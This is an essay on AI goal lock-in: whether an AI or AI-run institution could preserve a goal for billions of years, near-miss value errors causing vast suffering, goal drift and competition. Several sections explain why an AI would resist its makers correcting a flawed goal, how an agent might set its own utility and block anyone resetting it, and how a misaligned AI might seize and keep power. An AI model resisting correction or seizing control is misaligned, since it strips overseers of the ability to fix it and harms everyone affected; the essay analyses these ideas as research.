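# Error correction, locked-in AI goals and how long a near-miss suffering outcome could last

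## What it means to lock in an AI's goal, and what a near miss is

Goal lock-in is the possibility that a powerful AI system, or an institution that runs on such systems, keeps pursuing one goal for an extremely long time because nothing replaces it. The philosophers and AI researchers who write about it usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Much of their interest is in how long the results of a mistake could last if a powerful AI ended up with a slightly wrong goal.

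Past attempts at permanence have not lasted long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish invasion. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman cite both in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) and argue that the usual causes of collapse (invasion, the death of leaders, new technology, revolt) might matter much less in a world with AGI. A dictator's successor may have different goals, but software does not age and its owners can copy it exactly, which is why discussions of lock-in include figures like a billion years.

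### Goals, drift and lock-in

In this literature, a system's goal is whatever its choices tend to bring about. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and he adds in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that this definition applies whatever the goal or the system's design. Theorists often write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The system then picks the action with the highest expected number. An AI, like a person, may have a goal in the looser sense without containing an explicit utility function.

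Goal drift is a change in what a system pursues that its earlier self did not intend. Suppose engineers build an AI to carry out whatever a parliament decides. Its behaviour will change after every election without any drift, but it has drifted if years of learning leave it serving one party regardless of the vote. Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, allows for the same exception in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* He defines preserving a goal as preventing drift, except perhaps where the current goal approves of the change.

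The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman). He thinks humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures. The futures he lists in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) are extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

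Ord's definition doesn't specify for whom change must be impossible. Suppose an AI's makers give it the job of enforcing a constitution forever, along with control of the army and the police. The AI could physically repeal the constitution tomorrow, but it never will, because its makers gave it no motive to. Whether change is "possible" here depends on whether the AI counts among those with the option. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman drop Ord's definition because it leaves this open. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a later essay from the same organisation, similarly objects that a test of whether society can escape leaves out rulers who could change their minds and reshape society but won't. The essay treats such rulers as one of the central cases the term should cover.

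Under the replacement definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less so afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. This observer only needs to predict whether anyone will repeal the constitution, not decide who has the power to do so.

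The definition has drawbacks, some of which its authors admit. It covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions and a society that has reflected for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence. Lock-in also doesn't require anything to stay the same. If it mattered for the very long run whether the United States or China came to dominate the world, the moment that settled the contest could count as lock-in even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

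A locked-in goal must pass the same predictive test and also persist: once in control, it is very unlikely to be replaced for a very long time. It need not last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are willing to speak of lock-in that eventually ends, for example when a civilisation meets aliens after a billion years, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

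### Near misses and suffering risks

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds and does great damage because it comes so close. Tomasik uses the term this way on his site Reducing Suffering, and it means roughly the opposite in accident reporting, where a near miss is an incident in which nobody got hurt. He usually contrasts this with the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AGI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would not aim to fill the universe with creatures that can feel. An AI with almost-human values might well create them but get something about their lives wrong. His examples range from a reversed sign in the goal to a future full of supposedly happy minds that are in fact mentally ill.

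He worries about what Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call a suffering risk: the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has occurred on Earth so far. They sort these outcomes by how suffering is spread over people and time. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a possibly small fraction of the population lives in hellish conditions at some point, and the population is so large that their suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", more people at some point have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, the same is true when counting everyone who will ever live.

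A near miss can be a catastrophe without lasting long, because an astronomical suffering outcome can be brief if enough minds exist at once. A net suffering outcome might also be a bad period that later, happier ages outweigh, and Sotala and Gloor note that some moral theories would accept it in that case. In their account, lock-in prevents this recovery because the world is "locked into" conditions that never improve.

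Tomasik grants that an AI far more capable than its makers would surely work out what they meant eventually, but he doubts whether it would care enough to fix the error.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

The classic reason for thinking it would not care comes from Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, which describes tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. He imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to change its goal so that it enjoys burning them. To use invented numbers, say the agent gains one point for each book preserved and loses one for each book destroyed. If it keeps its goal, it will save a thousand books and score 1,000. If it lets the arsonist change its goal, its future self will burn a thousand books, for a score of minus 1,000. The future self would be perfectly content with the fire, but the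 agent resists the change because it has to choose now, using its current goal, which favours books.

The argument applies to any goal whose success depends on what the agent does later, even one that its makers specified badly. An AI with a near-miss goal would see its makers' correction as a threat to that goal, just as the book lover sees the arsonist as a threat to books.

Omohundro extends the point from outside interference to self-improvement. An AI that rewrites its own software risks changing its goal by accident, and even a subtle change could make everything it does afterwards much worse by its present standards. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves carefully before making changes and to state their goals explicitly. He lists three exceptions. First, a goal can refer to its own representation, as in "maximise the time for which the utility function stored in me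 equals zero". Second, a goal can take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting parts it never expects to use. Third, an agent in conflict with others may gain by giving itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms it, and letting its rivals see this, because the threat then becomes credible. He thinks the first two are unlikely in practice and calls the third, which he credits to Shulman, more interesting.

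These are informal arguments about imagined agents. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the core of them into mathematics. In their model an agent acts on the world step by step, and each action can also replace either its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or its utility function. Write u₀ for the utility function the agent has now, uₜ for the one it will have at a later time t, and hₜ for everything that has happened by then. Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to later times, there are two obvious ways to evaluate a plan:

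- by the present goal: the expected sum of u₀(hₜ) over all future times;
- by whatever goal is in force at the time: the expected sum of uₜ(hₜ).

An agent that uses the second sum has a reason to swap its goal for one that is trivially easy to satisfy. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1, after which it only needs to stop anyone from setting it back. A different fault arises if the agent does not foresee what a modification will do to its later choices, because it can then wreck its goal without meaning to. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modification and judges the future by its current utility function. ("Harmless" means harmless to the original goal. If that goal is a near miss, the same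 property is what preserves the harm.)

Bill Hibbard had similarly concluded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that his agent would not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues credit him with showing that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They prove that all optimal policies essentially do, even for an agent that can make any modification at any time. Both results concern what an agent would choose, so they don't cover hardware faults or learning that shifts an agent's values without the agent deciding to change them.

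Some philosophers think that even the claim about choice goes too far. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with a slightly simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't press it, she no longer has the goal on the second day. But on the first day she still wants a blue wall and knowingly fails to do something it requires, which the critic calls irrational at the moment of decision.

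The critic seems right about any agent that plans ahead as Marian does on her first day, which is the kind Everitt and colleagues describe. The philosophers' paper still narrows Omohundro's claim. An agent's design may or may not make it judge the future by its present goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent will protect its goal. Southan says in the same discussion that the paper has a narrow target, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons.

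### Measuring how long a goal lasts

An agent can try to protect its goal and fail. To compare claims about how long it would succeed, it helps to have a hazard rate: the chance per year that the locked-in goal loses control, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate is a constant h, the goal gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. For small h that is very nearly

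e^(−hT).

A 90% chance of lasting a billion years requires hT to be about 0.105, so h must be about 1 in 10 billion per year. If h were ten times higher, the chance would fall to about 35%.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 37% |
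| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 90% |

No track record could establish a rate as low as one failure in 10 billion years, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old. After a thousand years without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 300 years. Anyone who claims a rate near the benchmark has to argue from how the system works and what could threaten it.

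If corrupted storage, changed behaviour and outside attack are independent dangers, the total hazard rate is the sum of their separate rates and depends mostly on the largest. Perfect storage therefore adds little to how long a goal lasts if the AI holding it has a one-in-a-million chance of being conquered each year.

The hazard rate need not stay constant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start with enough stability to last a few decades and then keep investing in more stability. Suppose its hazard rate begins at 1% a year and halves every decade. The hazards over all future time then add up to about 0.14, which gives the goal roughly an 87% chance of never losing control. At a steady 1% a year, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The benchmark of 1 in 10 billion is therefore best read as an average over the whole billion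 years, and the early years can be much riskier.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a goal could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, given error correction and a dominant system. Error correction means keeping enough redundancy in stored or processed data to detect and undo random faults. A dominant system is an AI system or AI-run institution with uncontested military and economic power. Tomasik leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve, and cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects competition to shift even well-protected values. Tomasik also explores the near-miss view, which is about what goal would be worst to preserve. The disagreement over durability is about whether a stored goal can stay free of errors, whether an unchanged record keeps behaviour unchanged, and whether rivals, aliens or physics would end the arrangement anyway.

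## The case that a goal could be kept for billions of years

The suggestion that AI could make a society stable for billions of years circulated for some time without a detailed argument. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, listed it as a weak point of his own series of essays on AI. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, tries to supply the missing argument.

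### Three claims about what is possible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

- People could store very detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that pursue those goals competently and faithfully until something outside stops them, or until the goals themselves call for stopping.
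- If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

The storage claim covers what a goal means as well as the file that records it. Writing has preserved words for thousands of years, but it leaves a lot out. We can still read the Bible, but nobody can work out what its writers would have thought of a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. An AGI could spend a long time going through edge cases with an institution's founders to learn what they mean by a concept. The institution could then store the AGI's whole mind and question it later. If people learn to emulate human brains on computers, the institution could store emulations of the founders themselves. Digital error correction would protect these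 records from random faults.

The claim about faithful pursuit starts with rulers' reliance on humans, who also care about their own survival, status and sex lives. AGI could instead do every job the institution needs to survive, and its makers could test it in simulated crises, and perhaps read its thoughts, before trusting it. To guard against it changing as it learns, they could reset it to an earlier state or take votes among copies. To defend itself, a dominant institution could keep spare copies of everything it needs to rebuild and run enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might threaten it.

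This argument is about whether such an institution is feasible, not how likely it is. The paper acknowledges that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never revise, and that someone could reasonably argue that evolutionary pressure or moral reflection will probably shape the long-run future instead. The likelihood also depends on whether anyone would build one. To use invented numbers, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it's feasible, and a 10% chance that anyone would build it if it were, should give it a 6% chance of happening. This narrows the dispute with Tomasik, who asks whether civilisation will in fact preserve its goals. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still agree with him that drift is more likely.

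### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that the arguments for storage and defence "seem solid". They call the argument for faithful pursuit, which covers both giving an AI the intended goal and stopping that goal from drifting, somewhat less certain. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. This gap is serious at these timescales because a kind of drift that struck once in ten million years would be easy to overlook, yet it would end practically any attempt to keep a goal for a billion.

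They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up economic growth and new technology could last that long. It would have little to learn, and so few occasions for its values to change. Lasting billions of years is harder because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so the society would need space travel, which takes further technical progress. It might also meet aliens or discover unexpected physics, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years.

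Of these dangers, they think aliens are the likeliest to upset a locked-in society. Setting that risk aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. The lower figure seems to be a floor that they expect to hold even if parts of their reasoning are weak. Both figures are about whether someone could build such a society. A trillion years is a demanding test, because a 90% chance of lasting that long requires an average hazard rate of about 1 in 10 trillion per year, a thousand times lower than the rate for a billion years.

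### Why past regimes may be a poor guide

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that states have fallen for reasons that AGI could remove. They are answering the objection that every state in history has either fallen or is very young compared with billions of years, which looks like strong evidence against the idea that a goal could be kept that long.

Foreign intervention is one reason regimes end. Outsiders can conquer a state or unsettle its regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then went back to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. None of this could happen if one government covered the world. A world government hasn't been technically possible for long, so the lack of one so far is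 weak evidence about the future. AGI might also make one easier to set up. Powers that can't trust each other's promises could jointly design AI systems with the goal of upholding a compromise and give those systems the means to enforce it.

Ageing also threatens a goal's survival, because leaders die and their successors may change it. Caplan considers the succession of leaders by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI ruler wouldn't age, and spare copies would also protect it from accidents and assassins. It's unclear how much ending ageing would achieve by itself. The paper mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way first, so a ruler who doesn't age gains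 little unless AI deals with those dangers too.

New technology also changes values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. These changes would stop at "technological maturity", the point at which people have invented all the major technologies. They might stop much earlier under a dominant power, because new values often spread when the groups that hold them win wars or grow faster, and this matters only while the groups are fairly evenly matched. The paper acknowledges an exception. An institution might want to stay in power, obey a human population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology led the population to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of these three aims.

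The last threat is rebellion. Soldiers and police often decide whether a coup succeeds, by joining it or standing aside. If AI systems that share the regime's goal replace them, the regime's forces will not defect, and rebels would have to beat a vastly stronger opponent without inside help.

This is a good rebuttal, because past regimes relied on mortal and sometimes disloyal people and faced many rivals, so their history is weak evidence about a regime that has escaped all of those conditions. But it gives no positive reason to expect a hazard rate near 1 in 10 billion, and the paper doesn't claim that its list of causes is complete. The remedies also depend on the same AI systems, which would replace the mortal officials, do the work of the soldiers and maintain the lead over rivals. A hidden flaw in those systems' goals could therefore bring back several of the old causes of collapse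 at once.

### Whether a stable state is only a matter of time

Another argument for eventual lock-in doesn't depend on any particular technology. Suppose a society has the same small chance p every year of entering a state that it will never leave. The chance that it is still outside such a state after T years is about e^(−pT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If p is 1 in 10,000, the society has a 63% chance of having entered such a state after 10,000 years and a 99.995% chance after 100,000. Tomasik compares goal stability to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around at random for long enough might fall in, and it then stays there until something knocks it out or destroys the course.

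The conclusion depends on p not shrinking. If the chance is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves every century after that, the yearly chances add up to only 0.2 over all future time. The society then has about an 18% chance of ever entering the stable state, even if it survives forever. Tomasik himself notes that this may never happen. p might decline if, for instance, a civilisation spreads out in so many directions that no single power could take control of all of it.

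Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if stable states that now seem fairly likely ever become permanently very unlikely, then at least some minimal stabilisation has already happened. They would count the scattering of a civilisation as lock-in, since it permanently rules out global coordination. This is fair under their definition, which covers any important feature of the future that is no longer in much doubt. But it weakens the argument's conclusion, because it gives good reason to expect that something will become fixed, but not that it will be a goal. After a scattering, it would be settled that no single power will ever rule everything, while values could go on changing forever in each settlement.

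The ball can also leave the hole. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long a lock-in by AGI would last, uses k for the average hazard rate. The expected length of the lock-in is then 1/k − 1 years, or 999,999 years if k is one in a million. We can combine this with the chance of entry. A civilisation that enters stable states with yearly chance p, and leaves them with yearly chance k, spends in the long run a fraction

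p / (p + k)

of its time in them. With p at 1 in 10,000 and k at 1 in 1 million, that comes to 99%. If k is 1 in 1,000, it comes to 9%. Even the higher figure doesn't mean that one goal lasts, because the ball may fall into a different hole each time. Nor is k likely to be constant. The essay describes it as relatively high at first, while the AI may still have competitors on Earth, then lower as the AI expands into space, and higher again once it runs into other civilisations.

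### Building up stability gradually

Starting with a few decades of stability and adding more later spreads the effort over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it also lets a dominant group start before it knows how to make an AI's goals fully stable, or even before it has decided what those goals should be. The group might first make society safe from war and coups, reflect for hundreds of years, and become steadily less likely to depart from the views it has reached. There might then be no particular moment at which its values became locked in.

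Some rulers have wanted permanence. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", many of which later Egyptians demolished. AGI would give leaders a more ordinary reason to want stability. If it greatly speeds up technological and social change, centuries' worth of wars and shifts of power might happen within a few years. Leaders might then need a far more stable society than ours just to stay in power until they die of old age.

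Once a society had paid for things like the central enforcement of treaties and the constant vetting of important AI systems, a few more orders of magnitude of stability might be cheap, although the paper notes that other factors could make each further step more expensive. A society with AGI would probably be rich enough to afford it, according to the paper, which suggests that getting the powerful to agree would be a much larger obstacle than the money.

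### MacAskill's case that it could happen soon

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill moves from whether a goal could last that long towards how likely this is. He is answering people who think that, apart from preventing extinction, the effects of anything we do now will fade over very long periods. He grants that civilisation has always been in flux, but argues that this doesn't mean it always will be, just as the ball in a spinning roulette wheel eventually settles in one of the slots.

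Some of the mechanisms MacAskill lists would give people more control over the future. A government could have an AGI enforce a constitution, then reload the original AGI from time to time to check that its successors still follow it. Rulers might live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People will also be able to design the beings that come after them, most of which he expects to be AI, and a dictator would not need to spy on subjects he had designed to approve of him. Finally, people may learn to edit their own minds. Someone could then give himself a lasting desire to obey a religious teacher, which would keep him from changing his mind later.

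Other mechanisms would reduce disruption. Inventions stop upsetting the political order once there is little left to invent, and better forecasting would save rulers from some mistakes. If power became concentrated in one place, there would be no outside competitors. (MacAskill adds that dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, which could lead to terrible suffering even if no AI misunderstood human values.) Even if no one dominates, defence might become so much easier than attack, particularly between star systems, that whoever settles a system first can keep it.

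A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asks whether several undying powers with conflicting values would fight, leaving natural selection to decide the outcome. The best answer on MacAskill's list is easy defence, which would stop any power from conquering the others. But that would keep territory divided between several goals. For one goal to control everything, its holder must already be dominant.

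MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a short hold on power that is used to gain a permanent one. For example, a world government that is very likely to last 10 years uses that time to make itself very likely to last another 20, then another 40, and so on. If the periods keep doubling, it needs only 27 of them to pass a billion years. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, the government has only about a 6% chance of surviving all 27. With a 99% chance, it has about a 76% chance of surviving all 27, but it would still fall eventually if the process went on forever. For indefinite lock-in, the chance of surviving each period has to keep rising, quickly enough that the risks from all the remaining periods add up to a small total.

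Lock-in could begin long before AGI. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have achieved it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the liberal values in its constitution then pass into AI-enforced institutions.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century shift the odds to 80–20 in either direction, the variance falls to 1,600. That is a drop of a little over a third, but it still leaves a great deal undecided. The estimate is his personal judgement, and it covers every kind of lasting influence, including who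 ends up owning which stars. It therefore doesn't imply a one-in-three chance that a single goal will last for billions of years.

His timing depends on forecasts about AI. In 2025 he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. In his summary for Forethought he gave a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress) would start within ten years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. It uses "lock-in" for either a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave or the point at which civilisation begins to head towards one. That state could again be a division of space between several groups.

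### What carries over to an AI with a distorted goal

Most of this argument assumes that people can give AI the goals they intend, which researchers call alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe alignment as unsolved and don't discuss whether stable institutions could exist after a misaligned AI takes over. They say only that a failure of alignment probably wouldn't leave humans in charge of a world like today's, because misaligned AI systems would be more likely to rule it.

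Their standard for success is looser than it may sound. The AI needn't be superhuman. A dominant institution could ban less careful competitors, so the AI's makers could take as long as they liked. The AI's values wouldn't have to match its makers' exactly. A group might prefer an AGI that "mostly" shares its values and never has to hand them on again, rather than many human generations that each pass on a slightly altered version. An approximate match seems fine for an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, since it could misjudge some odd cases and still stop every flagrant one. It's much riskier for an AI that decides what kinds of minds to create, because the mismatch might concern whether those minds suffer.

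If people locked in a goal like that, the same arguments for durability would apply to their mistake, since they would have built the institution to last. As a safeguard, they could design the institution to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is plausibly a good idea, but it helps only if the AI got those exceptions right.

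An AI might instead seize power with a goal that nobody meant to give it. The storage argument still applies in full, because error correction protects a bad goal just as well as a good one. The defence argument also applies if the AI becomes dominant, although it would have to do so without the agreement of the world's major powers. It would also try to protect its goal, for the reason Omohundro gives. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's 2021 definition, which requires only an AGI "singleton" (a single decision-maker at the highest level) whose values don't change over time, regardless of who chose those values or whether anyone did. *Beyond Existential Risk* also allows that AGI systems might set up self-perpetuating structures of their own.

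The argument for faithful pursuit is harder to apply to a near miss. It assumes people who understand how training produces goals, can read an AI's thoughts and can check it against a version they trust. An AI with a distorted goal probably exists because its makers lacked some of that understanding, and it would start with the same gap. To build successors, or even to keep learning safely, it would have to work out what its own goal is and how to pass it on, perhaps from learned habits that contain no clear statement of it. It could save copies of itself to consult later, and it might be a much better researcher than its makers, but its goal could drift until it solved the problem. A near miss caused by poor understanding of alignment may therefore be less durable, at least at first, than one that careful people lock in on purpose.

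## The case that goals will drift or be displaced

Control of the world by one goal can end in two ways. The agent's goal may change, which is goal drift, or the agent may keep its goal but lose power to others with different goals, which is displacement. People who doubt that lock-in will happen expect both to be common. Displacement is the stronger objection to the case for lock-in, because error correction does nothing to prevent it.

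### The record of change

Tomasik first points to how much values have already changed. Humans don't value what their fish ancestors valued. Medieval peasants might be horrified by modern sexual freedom and equality between the sexes, and early Christians would probably call many of today's liberal churches heretical.

He then imagines a small mammal, 50 million years ago, that can read and do science. It studies its ancestors, finds that their tails have grown steadily since the dinosaurs died out (a trend Tomasik made up), and predicts ever longer tails. Tomasik thinks it is no safer to predict a compassionate far future from a few centuries of declining cruelty and widening moral concern. By default, he assumes that our descendants will differ from us as much as we differ from that mammal, in their values as well as their bodies. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that this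 time is different.

History seems like the right place to start, but it can't settle the matter. The mammal had no way to fix the length of its descendants' tails. Tomasik grants that people can't copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier state of their brains, and that this partly explains why institutions built to preserve traditional values have failed. If AGI removes those limits, there is at least a specific reason to think it will differ from the historical cases, though nobody has tested this.

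### What the Copernican argument rules out

Tomasik also appeals to a version of the Copernican principle, the idea that we should distrust conclusions that give us a special place. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, so it would be very surprising if humans of the 21st century happened to be the ones whose values last for billions more. He compares expecting this to believing that you are the smartest person alive, which is true of somebody but false of almost everyone who believes it.

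The argument counts against the survival of present human values, but not against some later goal becoming permanent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that lock-in happens eventually, and that it is equally likely to happen in any of the next 10,000 centuries. The chance that it happens in this century is then only 0.009%, even though it is still 90% likely that some goal will end up in lasting control. Tomasik thinks values might become permanent at some point, though probably not soon, and that by then they might be almost completely alien to us.

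Even against present values, the argument depends on assuming that lock-in is no more likely in one century than in another. If AGI makes lock-in possible, lock-in is much more likely in the century when AGI arrives, and that century could be ours. The timing matters for near misses because an AI can only narrowly miss human values if someone builds it while people still hold those values. After a million years of drift, its makers would be aiming at different values.

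### Why change may speed up first

All cultures share some moral rules, which suggests that human values have stayed fairly stable in some respects. Tomasik thinks this is partly because people have similar brains, which evolve slowly and can't change their whole architecture at once. Software can change that way, so he expects AGI to speed up value drift considerably unless somebody makes a vigorous effort to stop it. Competition could make this worse by pushing rival AI systems to improve themselves quickly, even when this makes it less certain that their goals will survive.

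Editing can also undo drift. Tomasik acknowledges that a government could remove rebellious impulses from an agent's code, which makes permanent conformity more likely than it was in the past. Whether editing causes drift or prevents it depends on who controls the editing. As long as many groups are changing their AI systems in a hurry, goals could shift faster than human values ever have. If one group gains control over all such changes, it can use the same tools to keep goals fixed.

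That assumes there is a distinct goal to edit. Tomasik thinks AGI might be more like a society, made of many interacting parts with no overall utility function. Economies and ecosystems work like this, and so do human brains, whose competing impulses grow stronger and weaker in ways that are hard to predict. He quotes Hanson's observation that small parts that encode values become harder to isolate in larger and more complex systems. Such a system's goal could change without any of its parts changing theirs, because some parts gained influence over others. A world government made up of many agents would have the same problem.

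### Competition between agents that never change

Hanson considers AI systems designed to avoid all this. Engineers might keep an AI's values in a small, modular part, store it redundantly, and insulate it from changes elsewhere in the system. He thinks such AIs may drift much less than humans do, but he still expects their values to drift in the sense that matters for the world as a whole, because of competition and shifts in who has influence (quoted in Tomasik).

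Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose AIs with goal A control 99% of the world's resources and AIs with goal B control the other 1%. No AI ever changes its goal, but B's resources grow faster than A's by 0.1 percentage points a year, perhaps because B's owners spend less on things they enjoy. After t years, the ratio of A's resources to B's is

99 × e^(−0.001t).

After 10,000 years, that is about 0.0045, which leaves A with less than half of 1% of the total. Even if the error correction that Forethought's paper describes had worked perfectly and kept every copy of goal A intact, it would have made little difference.

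One reply is that A's owners can see what is happening and copy B. Whatever its ultimate goal, an AI can save and fight as hard as its rivals until it is safe, then pursue that goal. This works only if the competition ends. If it never does, A has to keep behaving like B forever, and the world looks much as it would if B had won. Copying B may also take extra resources, because an AI that cares about its goal has to check that each successor shares it, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the check. A near-miss goal could be a particular handicap, since an AI that wants to fill the world with almost-human minds must either spend resources on them or delay creating them.

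In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that the book mixes up two routes to lasting values. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from deviating. In the other, competition in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking over. He points out that immortality is not enough for a takeover, because many immortals could compete with one another. For example, bacteria compete, and biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal.

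Hanson doesn't think immortality is enough for stable values either. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age as an animal does, but it "consistently rots" and its values often change too. These examples are good evidence that immortality alone doesn't keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against the proposals of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which add votes among copies and resets to an earlier state, because a firm can't restore its founding staff in this way.

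Hanson's position allows for lasting values, since competition could itself produce them. But they would be the values best at spreading, whether or not anyone wanted them.

### Whether capital owners could keep their share

AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) gives a reason to think that competition might leave the balance between values roughly where it was. Christiano starts with a simple model in which whoever controls this year's resources controls what they produce next year. Owners who care mostly about the future reinvest everything, while others consume part of what they have, so the patient owners gradually end up with nearly all the resources. After that the shares stay fixed, so someone with 1% of the world's resources keeps 1% as the total grows.

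Christiano says this model has been untenable so far, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present. People are the most important resource, and wealth cannot buy control over the next generation. He thinks machines able to do all human work would change this, and he goes through the main obstacles.

| Why a 1% share doesn't last today | What machine labour might change |
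|---|---|
| Each generation forms its own values | Owners choose the values of the machines they build |
| Wages take most of world output, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of it | Someone with 1% of the machines also gets 1% of the income from labour |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share the owner's values may have political representation of their own |
| Owners die, and their managers have slightly different values | Copies of one manager can carry on indefinitely |

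Christiano also considers luck. If accidents destroy some of everyone's wealth, the world grows more slowly. If one owner's loss is a windfall for some random person, then someone who owns 1% of everything also owns 1% of the machines that could receive it. He finds the whole argument "plausible though very far from certain". He worries that the arrival of machine intelligence might shift much of the world's influence to machines with alien values, and that the same process would then preserve those values.

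Tomasik first replies that investors own different things. Some back Google and others back Pets.com, an online pet shop that soon failed. Index funds, which hold a little of every listed company, would even out these differences only if everyone used them, and they leave out some investments, such as stakes in very young companies. Influence also depends on other kinds of luck, such as having been close friends at college with a future president. When a reader made a similar objection, Christiano agreed that his argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation".

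That claim is much weaker than it may sound, because it allows almost every owner to lose everything. Suppose 128 owners start with equal shares. Once a century, those who still have a share pair off and toss a fair coin, and the winner of each pair takes everything the loser has. At the start, each owner's expected future share is 1/128, as the model predicts, but after seven centuries one owner has everything.

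So luck makes it very hard to predict which goal will last, but one still may. If no new goals appear, luck can eliminate all but one. A near-miss goal held by one of the 128 owners would have less than a 1% chance of being the one that survives, but if it did, it would control everything.

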